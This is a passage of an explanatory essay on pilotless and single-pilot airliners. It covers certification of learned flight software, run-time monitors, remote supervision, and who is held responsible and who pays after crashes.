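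The dispute affected how the researchers worked. The project's consultation group included Airbus, Embraer and Dassault as well as the pilots' associations. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, explains that EASA kept the project out of public conferences and asked the researchers to stop updating its website because the subject was so sensitive.

EASA has not ruled out smaller crews. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors alertness and reduces workload, and to prove its benefits in aircraft that still have two pilots. This order is sensible because, with a second pilot present, an airline can count how often the monitor detects a problem first and how often it raises a false alarm, without anyone having to depend on it. Such trials would not show how pilots behave after 150 minutes alone, so eMCO would still need separate experiments,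 with many more crews than the 14 tested so far.

### One pilot may be worse than two or none

Even if eMCO and SiPO are steps towards aircraft without pilots, the risk may not change steadily along the way. It could rise when the first pilot leaves and fall when the second does. For example, if airliners had two fatal accidents per 10 million flights with two pilots, they might have four with one pilot, and then either one or 20 with no pilot. EASA's study compares two pilots with one, so its results are consistent with either case.

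Flying with one pilot could be worse than flying with two or none, because it would have the weaknesses of both. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered several replacements for the second pilot, including a trained flight attendant, more automation, and a ground operator who would help several flights when needed. With any of these, the only pilot could still collapse during take-off or landing, and the aircraft would have to continue and land by itself. They conclude that a single-pilot airliner must, in practice, be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor the flight and make any decisions that nobody had foreseen.

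With one pilot, an airline would have paid for nearly all the technology of a pilotless aircraft and would still have a person aboard who can get bored, fall asleep or make a mistake that no colleague catches. That person could also crash the aircraft deliberately, as the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 did after locking the captain out of the cockpit, and would have no colleague to lock out. To justify keeping the pilot, he or she would have to do more good in unforeseen emergencies than harm at other times. That may well be true, given how often crews have rescued aircraft from faults that designers missed, but nobody has measured it.

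Most of the obstacles that EASA lists for eMCO come from the limits of the human body. An aircraft without pilots has no pilot who must stay awake, recover from sleep or go to the toilet, and it needs no camera to detect whether a pilot is ill. It still needs cross-checking, because although software does not make a tired person's slips, it can act on false data, as it did on the 737 MAX. Something independent of the software must then detect the error.

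## Safeguards required before software may fly an aircraft

An aircraft without pilots would need more safeguards than an independent check on its software. Its maker would first have to certify the design, and regulators are still working out how to do that for learned components. In flight, a monitor and a remote supervisor could catch some faults that certification missed, and limits on where the aircraft flies could reduce the harm from the rest.

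### One in a billion, for each failure

Certification starts with a list of the things that could go wrong. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large aircraft, engineers sort these failure conditions by how bad the result would be:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
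| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, not to the aircraft as a whole. Makers must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however rare.

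British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left an allowance of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

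10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The assumption of 100 catastrophic conditions may not hold for autonomous control. Software that takes over the pilots' work can also fail in ways that only pilots could before, such as choosing a bad place to divert. If this raised the number of conditions to 1,000, an aircraft could meet the target for each one and still have a catastrophic failure every million hours. Airlines now have about one fatal accident per 14 million hours from all causes, assuming an average flight of two and a half hours. The FAA warns that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

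Removing the crew also changes how engineers classify failures. They may count on pilots to deal with a failure if doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength. A fault that two pilots can handle with a checklist might therefore be classified as major, but could be catastrophic with no pilots aboard.

These frequencies suit parts that break at a measurable rate. Code does not wear out, so engineers control software errors through the development process. They give each program a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

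Much of this work is tracing code to requirements. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew before a stall. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the warning system (sound an alarm at a certain angle of attack), then into detailed requirements for the software, and finally into code. Anyone checking the work must be able to trace every requirement to code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in the code can affect the outcome on its own.

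Tracing lowers the risk of coding errors and forgotten functions. It cannot show that the original requirement was right. For example, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX largely did what Boeing had specified.

### Why a learned component breaks the chain

A company that wants software to find a runway in a camera image can write the top requirement in the usual way, but it then trains a neural network on thousands of pictures instead of deriving detailed requirements. Training produces a large set of weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, and no engineer can point to the weights that handle a wet runway. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that conventional methods still work for the program that does the arithmetic. Engineers can therefore show that the computer uses the weights correctly, but they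 cannot trace the weights to the requirement.

Engineers also cannot easily list the ways a network might fail, since some of its odd behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand. This weakens certification at its first step. The problem is worse for software that keeps learning in service, because it soon differs from the version the regulator approved. The FAA treats such software as a research topic and concentrates on networks that engineers freeze after training.

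EASA asks for other evidence in place of the missing links. The maker of the runway camera would first define an operating domain, such as daylight landings on paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. It would then show that its training and test pictures represent the whole domain, including low sun and patches of snow, and that people labelled them correctly. Unrepresentative data can also make a system unsafe for some people. The FAA's example is a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

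The maker must also show that the network generalises, meaning that it works on pictures it has never processed. If it made no errors on a million independent test pictures, that would show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about three per million, by the same arithmetic that applies to test flights. Successive frames of one video are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence. But one misread frame need not cause a crash if the software compares many frames before acting.

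Explainability means that users and authorities have enough information to understand a system's limits and outputs. When nobody is aboard, explanations mostly help engineers before a flight and investigators after it. Once the aircraft is in service, its operator must monitor it for declining performance and changes in the input data. New runway lights, for instance, could cause errors in the camera system even if the software has not changed. This monitoring can keep a fault from causing harm across a fleet, but only after at least one aircraft has encountered it.

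European guidance is further along for software that interprets images than for software that controls the aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists mainly visual uses for aircraft in flight, such as detecting other traffic and runways. EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and its June 2026 draft guidance adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This technique matters more for flight control, but in 2023 Hobbs and Li thought it still needed research before anyone could write certification criteria.

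The FAA expects its existing rules to cover frozen networks, because they already require any system to do its job and to fail acceptably. It admits that the detailed guidance for software is inadequate, and wants companies to gain experience with functions whose failure would be minor. With NASA, it is also studying a different kind of argument, in which the maker must establish three properties:

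- Intent: the specification describes what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification describes.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does is harmless.

The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. In 2024 the agency thought agreed methods for the most critical frozen networks might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such software with confidence.

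### A monitor and a backup

If engineers cannot verify a learned controller, they can put a simpler program that they can verify between it and the control surfaces. Hobbs and Li consider this arrangement, run-time assurance, the likeliest near-term way to certify advanced controllers. One cycle might last a tenth of a second:

1. Sensors measure the aircraft's position, height, speed and attitude.
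2. The learned controller calculates a command, such as to continue descending.
3. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be after one more cycle under that command, and whether the backup could still keep it clear of the ground from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the control surfaces. If not, the monitor blocks it, and the backup levels the wings and climbs.
5. The sensors take new measurements, and the cycle starts again.

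Engineers can verify the monitor without knowing why the controller produced the command. Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s away from the ground, works the same way, but it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned controller and contains no machine learning. Its record shows that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, but it guards mainly against one danger, flying into terrain that is mapped and does not move.

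Timing is critical. Suppose an aircraft is descending over flat ground at w metres per second, the backup takes τ seconds to respond, and it then slows the descent by a metres per second every second. The height needed for recovery is:

h = wτ + w²/2a

An aircraft descending at 10 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop its descent if it accelerates upward at 2.5 metres per second squared after a two-second delay. With a five-second delay it needs 70 metres, so it would hit the ground if the monitor were set to switch at 40. A larger margin would prevent this but would also interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

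False data can make the monitor fail even when its timing is right. If the monitor and the controller read the same faulty altimeter, both calculations will be wrong. A mistaken monitor can also take control from a controller that is working properly. Separate sensors of different types lower these risks. Adding more copies of a learned controller would help much less, since identical networks would make the same mistake.

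Sometimes no backup action is safe, either. A self-driving car in trouble can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. It cannot climb if all its engines have failed, and it can circle only until its fuel runs low. The FAA asks why engineers would not use the backup as the main controller if it can guarantee safe flight. One answer is that a backup can keep an aircraft safe for a few minutes but cannot complete the flight, so something else has to land it.

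Run-time assurance therefore lowers the risk from commands that break a limit engineers can write down, but it does little to prevent bad decisions that stay within those limits. For example, an aircraft could fly a passenger with chest pains past a suitable airport without breaking any limit on altitude or speed.

### The supervisor on the ground

A remote supervisor can make that kind of decision. Joby's remote pilot supervised a single aircraft, though, and an airline that needed one supervisor for every aircraft would save much less labour than one whose supervisors each watched ten. Robotics researchers call the largest number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. If each machine can go u minutes without attention and then needs i minutes of it, the fan-out is roughly:

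F = 1 + u/i

If each aircraft needs three minutes of attention after every 27 minutes on its own, one supervisor can handle ten aircraft (a fan-out of ten), but only while nothing goes wrong. Suppose each aircraft has one emergency every 500 flight hours, and each emergency takes the supervisor's full attention for 20 minutes. With ten aircraft, the chance that another emergency begins before the supervisor has finished with the first is 0.6 percent. An aircraft would then have to wait for help about once every 83,000 flight hours. If every wait led to a crash, the crash rate would be 12,000 times the target for a catastrophic failure condition. With two aircraft per supervisor, it would still be about 1,300 times the target.

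These numbers are invented, and a spare supervisor could take over many of the overlapping emergencies. But emergencies cluster, because one line of thunderstorms can close an airport to all ten aircraft at once. The FAA's 2016 rules for small commercial drones allowed a remote pilot to operate only one at a time without a waiver. A higher ratio makes sense for large aircraft only if an aircraft in trouble can fly safely without human help for a while. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants regulators to ask whether that person could realistically do the job when something goes wrong.

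The aircraft must also respond safely when the data link fails. Before take-off, operators of large drones program the aircraft to continue along its planned route, circle at an agreed place until the link returns, or fly to a chosen airfield and land. In the United States, its transponder can send the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the link is down. A predictable response lets controllers keep other aircraft away, which is especially useful if they can no longer speak to the remote pilot. Joby's remote pilots talk to controllers through the aircraft's own radios, so losing the link can also cut off that contact.

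This plan works well if nothing else is wrong. If the link works 99.9 percent of the time and emergencies are as frequent as before, an emergency will begin with the link down about once every 500,000 flight hours. A second link through a different satellite or ground station would make this rarer, unless the same power failure or jammer disabled both. The software needs to handle the remaining emergencies alone.

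Cryptography can block most false commands. The ground station uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each command, and the aircraft rejects any command whose signature is wrong. A counter in each message lets the aircraft also reject a genuine order to descend that an attacker has recorded and sent again later. Software aboard can also reject a command to fly into a mountain, whoever sent it.

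A signature does not protect against a stolen key, a malicious supervisor, a corrupted software update or jamming. An attacker may not even need to send commands. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone in an authorised test in New Mexico. The drone's navigation system registered a climb that was not happening, so the drone descended until a safety pilot took over. Comparing GPS with other sensors, such as a radar altimeter, makes such attacks harder.

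### Limits on routes, weather and cargo

Because none of these safeguards prevents every failure, a regulator can also restrict flights to places where a failure would do less harm. The FAA demands less of experimental aircraft and small drones than of scheduled passenger flights. The agency suggests that software whose failure could cause a small drone to lose control might need only design assurance level D. By contrast, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

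Carrying only cargo removes the risk to passengers but not to people on the ground. In 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 freighter crashed into apartment blocks in Amsterdam, killing all four people aboard and 39 on the ground. Routes over sea or farmland lower that risk, although a freighter still has to take off and land, often near a town. Remote routes leave fewer runways within reach if an engine fails.

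Weather limits can keep software away from ice and thunderstorms it has not shown it can handle, but they depend on forecasts. If forecasts missed serious icing on one flight in 200, a fleet of 100 freighters, each making four flights a day, would meet it twice a day on average. An aircraft in such ice would be outside its operating domain and unable to stop, so its maker would have to show that it could recognise the ice and fly out of it. Years of flying in good weather would also give the regulator little reason to lift the limit.

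### Acceptable, or only less bad

The case for relying on safeguards does not require the software itself to be safe. Hobbs and Li argue that designing a safe AI may be practically impossible, but that people can still design one for safe use. Aviation has long taken this approach to engines that fail and pilots who fall ill, and flying is very safe because aircraft have spare engines and crews have a second pilot. On this view, an aircraft with an unreliable controller can be acceptable if the monitor, the supervisor and the limits on use together catch enough of the controller's errors.

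Layered safeguards may fail together. Suppose a monitor, a supervisor and an operating limit each miss one dangerous error in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if one error in 1,000 arises in a situation nobody foresaw and gets past all three, the combined rate is about one in 1,000, however good the layers are otherwise. Safeguards can also increase the total harm by making a risky activity respectable. If they cut the risk of a crash on each flight by 90%, but regulators then allowed 100 times as many flights, there would be ten times as many crashes.

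The argument about the number of flights is weaker where pilotless flights replace piloted ones, because the pilotless flights should then be compared with the crashes that crews would have had. The argument about shared blind spots is harder to answer. Running the whole system on piloted flights, without letting it control the aircraft, would expose some of them. Until that has been done on a large scale, nobody can justify multiplying the layers' failure rates together. A regulator could still reasonably allow freight flights over empty country, where few people would die if the estimated failure rate were wrong, well before allowing the same software on an airliner.

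Regulators differ on whether safeguards must address anything besides safety for deployment to be acceptable. The FAA puts the ethics of AI outside the scope of its roadmap, while EASA includes fairness and public confidence in its framework.

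## Who answers for a crash

When safeguards fail and people die, someone has to answer for it, in up to four ways. Somebody has to explain what happened so that others can prevent a repeat, and somebody has to compensate the injured and the families of the dead. A court may punish a company or a person, and people may judge someone morally to blame whether or not a court agrees. Autonomous control affects each of these differently, so the law could settle who pays compensation even when nobody is to blame.

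Aviation already separates explanation from the other three. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents, and leave blame to others. Software makes part of their work easier because they can feed the recorded sensor data into a copy of it and see whether it repeats the mistake, which they can't do with a pilot who has died. With a learned component, this test would show what the software did but perhaps not why, and investigators may need the maker's help to run it.

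### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. If the operator ignores the manual, the operator is responsible, and if the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the maker is.
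3. A machine that learns develops behaviour that nobody wrote and that neither the maker nor the operator can predict.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for all the harm it does.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by ruling out each candidate for blame. He argued that programmers who were open about a machine's limits are not to blame when it does something they could not predict. The officer who deploys it does not control what it then does. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. An airline operating an autonomous airliner would be in the officer's position.

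Suppose people die because a learned component mistakes a snowy taxiway for a runway, even though everyone was careful. The maker had tested the component thoroughly, the regulator had approved it, and the airline had used it only in approved conditions.

The third step of Matthias's argument is weaker for aircraft than for the machines he had in mind, because a network frozen before it enters service always produces the same output for the same picture. But nobody can test it on every possible picture, so some of its behaviour remains unpredictable.

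### Replies to the gap

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejected the claim that commanders have no control over the harm an autonomous weapon does, because they can decide whether to use it. An airline executive who puts pilotless aircraft into service has the same kind of control. People also blame each other for taking risks whose outcome they could not predict. Someone who fires a gun into the air does not know where the bullet will land, but is still to blame if it kills a neighbour. Unlike the shooter, an executive who had good evidence that the software was safer than a crew did not take an unreasonable risk, so control over the decision is not enough to make the executive blameworthy.

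In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard treats responsibility as a group of flexible practices, such as demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and thinks people can direct some of them at the machine itself. Engineers can correct faulty software, and a regulator can ground every aircraft that runs it. These measures protect future passengers, but they don't give bereaved families anyone who can admit to doing wrong.

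Peter Königs asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) why a responsibility gap would matter, even if one existed. A law that makes companies pay without proof of fault would give them a reason to take care even if nobody could blame them for a crash. Aviation has also had blameless disasters before. The public inquiry into the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, traced them to metal fatigue and did not find anyone negligent. One problem remains, which John Danaher called the retribution gap in 2016. People want to punish someone after a disaster, and if nobody deserves it, they may punish the wrong person.

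Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take the problem more seriously in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguish gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in officials' answerability to the public, and in "active" responsibility, which means knowing one's duties and carrying them out before anything goes wrong. They want designers to make sure particular people understand the system and their own role in it. For example, the maker of the runway software could have a duty to collect pictures of snow, and a named manager at the airline could have a duty to stop flights after a set number of false readings. Investigators could then ask who had failed in which duty.

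This suits aviation well, because certification already assigns duties. It would leave a much smaller gap, limited to crashes in which everyone did what they reasonably should have. Those crashes are misfortunes and a reason to compensate families generously, but they are a weak reason to ban the software unless it causes more deaths than pilots do.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take too much of the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

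Elish's main aviation case is Air France 447, in which the automation left two co-pilots to handle a failure they had hardly practised for. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public attention settled on those mistakes much more than on the design and training that had made them likely. In an earlier study of aviation, she and Tim Hwang found that people kept holding pilots responsible as automation took over more of the flying. After an aircraft on autopilot collided with another, an American court ruled in 1949 that the pilot still had to keep a constant lookout while using the autopilot.

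Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

How a crash is described can also shift blame. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling on the 737 MAX by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, attributes both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to the flight software. Yet prosecutors had accused Boeing of misleading the regulator about those same changes.

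Operators are not always scapegoats. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings 9525 had full control. Anyone who calls an operator a moral crumple zone has to show how little control that operator had.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of this control. In its simplest form it is:

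Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the automation's recommendation, Z is the action the human and the machine end up taking, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the action before learning the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The human's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action and 1 if it reveals nothing about the action.

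In a hypothetical case, software recommends landing half the time and breaking off the approach the other half, so H(Z) is one bit. If the pilot overrides one in ten recommendations of each kind, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the pilot's share is 47 percent. If the pilot overrides one in 100, the share is 8 percent.

Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and harmless things, where one object in five is a target and a human makes every final decision. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling the objects apart, the human's share of influence over the outcome is below 20 percent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. When they are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor. A person can therefore make every final decision and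 still have almost no influence. Douer and Meyer warn that holding such a person responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability.

The model assumes a rational human who knows how good the machine is, and it measures influence, not fault. A pilot who ignored the software and decided by coin toss would score 100 percent. A supervisor who followed the software on a million flights and overruled it once to prevent a crash would score almost nothing, even though preventing crashes is the purpose of the job.

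A court also has to judge a single flight, but ResQu gives an average over many decisions. An older model that Douer and Meyer discuss scores a single event as 1/(N + 1), where N is the fewest other things that would have had to change for the person's action to decide the outcome. A pilot who alone could have prevented the crash scores 1. If a separate fault would have destroyed the aircraft anyway, the pilot scores one half. This score is closer to what judges ask about causation, but it does not measure whether the pilot acted reasonably.

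### Who pays

Compensation depends much less on who was in control. The Montreal Convention of 1999 covers most international airline flights. If a passenger dies or suffers bodily injury in an accident on board, the airline must pay for proven losses up to a limit, even if it did nothing wrong. Since 28 December 2024 the limit per passenger has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit of the International Monetary Fund), or roughly $200,000. The airline must also pay for losses above the limit unless it proves that neither it nor its staff or agents were negligent, or that someone else's negligence was the only cause.

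These rules don't depend on having a pilot, so families could still claim up to the limit after a pilotless crash. Larger claims are less certain. When a crew makes a mistake, the airline has great difficulty proving that nobody on its side was negligent. With no crew, it could argue that the software's maker was solely to blame, and the families would then have to sue the maker. The convention does not protect people on the ground, whose claims depend mainly on national law.

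The European Union's new product liability directive makes it easier for families to sue the maker. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier ones. Families have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. Makers are also liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

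Müller thinks people who work on AI ethics tend to underestimate how much existing law, such as product liability, can cover. He also notes that victims of digital products struggle to identify the responsible company and prove what it did. The directive helps victims mainly with proof. It keeps a defence for makers who can show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence fits the snowy taxiway case, where careful engineers missed a fault that nobody knew how to find.

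Compensation can also take years. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes a family preparing to ask a federal jury in Illinois for damages over the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. This would be the third such jury to hear a claim over the crash.

### Who gets punished

Courts have found it much harder to decide whom to punish than who should pay. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447. The judges found that the companies had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The companies were still civilly liable, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

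The Paris appeals court reversed the acquittals on 21 May 2026 and held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible". The companies had blamed the pilots, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, as The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports. Her reasoning is close to Elish's. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people who died. MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) reports that both companies announced appeals, so the convictions are not yet final.

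If this view of causation survives, a maker could no longer argue that the crew's mistakes broke the link between its own failure and the deaths. The maker of a pilotless aircraft could not make that argument in any case, because there would be no crew.

A Paris court has since convicted another company, the Spanish airline Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter over an Air Algérie flight that crashed in the Sahel in 2014, killing all 116 people aboard. The court fined Swiftair €225,000 on 28 September 2026, after the families had waited more than 12 years, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

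The United States never charged Boeing with causing deaths. In January 2021 prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to defraud the government. They alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight software, and agreed not to pursue the case if Boeing met certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the later history. The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and O'Connor dismissed the charge in November.

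Under this last deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a $243.6 million fine, $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and $444.5 million for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million per victim. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but concluded that he had no authority to block it.

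Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case. In March 2026 the court refused, finding that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In May the court declined to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

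Prosecutors tried only one person, the former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Whether authority and accountability must match

The European and international pilots' unions, ECA and IFALPA, offer their own answer to the crumple zone in a joint position published in December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) summarises its central principle as "accountability and authority must align". People who answer for the outcome must understand the systems they use and have control over them that matches their responsibility. The unions conclude that AI should offer pilots options without giving them orders, that pilots must always be able to override it, and that humans must keep command.

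The principle explains why it was unfair to blame the Lion Air crew, who had authority over software that their manuals did not mention. It also explains why an override button is not enough, because the human in Douer and Meyer's example could overrule the machine every time and still had little influence.

But the principle that blame should match authority does not support the unions' conclusion that humans should stay in command. If a pilot would be blamed for more than he or she controls, a regulator can increase the pilot's authority or reduce the blame. A pilotless aircraft would satisfy the principle if the airline and the maker answered for every crash in proportion to what each controlled. The case for keeping humans in command therefore has to rest on safety or some other value.

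The standards organisation ASTM has published *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by a group that includes people from the drone company Wing and the air-taxi company Wisk. It argues that only people and organisations can be accountable, and that the airline should probably answer for its automation, as it already does for maintenance it contracts out. This is sensible for compensation, because families know which airline their relatives flew with. It works less well for blame, because an airline cannot check a neural network the way it can inspect a mechanic's repair. ASTM accepts that airlines would need more transparency from manufacturers.

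The same paper notes that US rules let the pilot in command, but not the airline, deviate from the flight rules in an emergency. Without a pilot in command, nobody could do so. Airlines might instead program the permitted exceptions in advance, with the regulator's approval. Whoever chose those exceptions would be exercising a captain's authority months before the flight, and should answer for them.

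### One crash, four arrangements

Suppose an airliner on an international flight approaches a European airport at dusk, after snow. The runway software lines it up with a taxiway, where it lands and hits a parked aircraft, killing 40 passengers. Anyone watching closely had 15 seconds in which they could have noticed the mistake and broken off the approach. The maker had tested the software in snow but not in this exact light, and no known method would have revealed the fault.

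With two pilots aboard, investigators have the software's data and a recording of what the pilots told each other. The airline pays up to the Montreal limit and probably beyond it, because to avoid paying more it would have to prove that neither pilot was careless during those 15 seconds. It could then try to recover money from the maker. A prosecutor could charge the pilots, the companies or both. The pilots are partly to blame if they had stopped looking outside, but less so if the airline had trained them to trust the display.

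With one pilot, the cockpit recording contains no conversation, so it is harder to find out what the pilot believed. The families' claims hardly change, but the suspicion that would have fallen on two people falls on one, who had nobody to point out the taxiway. If the airline and the regulator removed the second pilot without good evidence that something could replace that check, they deserve much of the blame.

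A remote supervisor who divided attention equally among ten aircraft would have had a one in ten chance of watching the one that crashed when the mistake appeared. The ground station's records would show which aircraft was on the screen. Unlike the pilots killed on Air France 447 and in the 737 MAX crashes, the supervisor would be alive to give evidence and stand trial. If the law made the supervisor pilot in command, a prosecutor would have an obvious defendant who had very little control over the outcome and is less to blame than whoever approved giving one person ten aircraft. The airline would still have to compensate the families, and it could not easily argue that only the maker was negligent, because it chose to give the supervisor that many aircraft.

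If no human was following the flight, investigators can only examine the flight data and test a copy of the software. The airline pays damages up to the liability limit. It might avoid paying more by proving that it was not negligent, and the maker might escape liability by showing that nobody could have found the defect. Families could then receive less money because nobody can be blamed. Lawmakers could prevent this by removing the maker's defence, or by making airlines pay in full for any crash of a pilotless aircraft.

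A prosecutor could charge only companies or their managers, and on these facts should charge nobody. If the maker had skipped the snow tests to meet a deadline, both the prosecutor and the families would have someone to blame. Because it didn't, this crash falls into the responsibility gap. European airlines must already appoint an accountable manager, and a regulator could require that person to sign off on the software and explain the decision publicly after a crash. The families would then have a person to question, even if that person had done nothing wrong.

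## Who bears the risk and who gains

Holding a company to account after a crash does not show that it was fair to put the victims at risk. Pilotless aircraft would spread their risks and gains unevenly. Airlines would save on wages, passengers might pay lower fares, pilots would lose work, and people living near airports could face a new danger without any obvious benefit.

### Hansson's account of fair risk

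Risk analysts usually multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results, and compare the sum with the total benefit. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this method ignores who benefits and who is harmed, so a large enough profit for one person would justify almost any danger to another.

Hansson gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one in 1,000 chance of dying, which means ten expected deaths. If the managers compared only expected deaths, they would have to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it may be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person.

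Hansson starts instead from a right not to have one's health or property put at risk by others. The right must have exceptions, or nobody could drive a car. If a risk always had to benefit the person who bears it, any pedestrian could forbid strangers to drive. But people can exchange risks. I may drive near you because you may drive near me, and one town may accept a factory that supplies another town if that town does the same in return. Such exchanges can still be unequal, since one class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than if it lived outside society. Hansson therefore proposes that a person may be put at risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

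If everyone had a veto, nobody could drive or heat a house with coal, so consent can't be the test, even though it would be simpler. Hansson calls his own rule preliminary, and it is vague about what counts as a fair share. Still, it would require a regulator to show that each person at risk can be given a reason to bear it.

### Passengers and people under the flight path

Passengers are in the best position to agree to the risk, because they would get any discount and can refuse to buy the ticket. Suppose a pilotless flight costs each of them $20 less and adds one chance in 10 million of dying. If a regulator values preventing a death at $15 million, the added risk is valued at $1.50, so each passenger gains $18.50 overall. Their consent is real only if the airline tells them before the sale that nobody will be in the cockpit, and if they have another way to travel. Someone who lives on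 an island with one airline has little choice.

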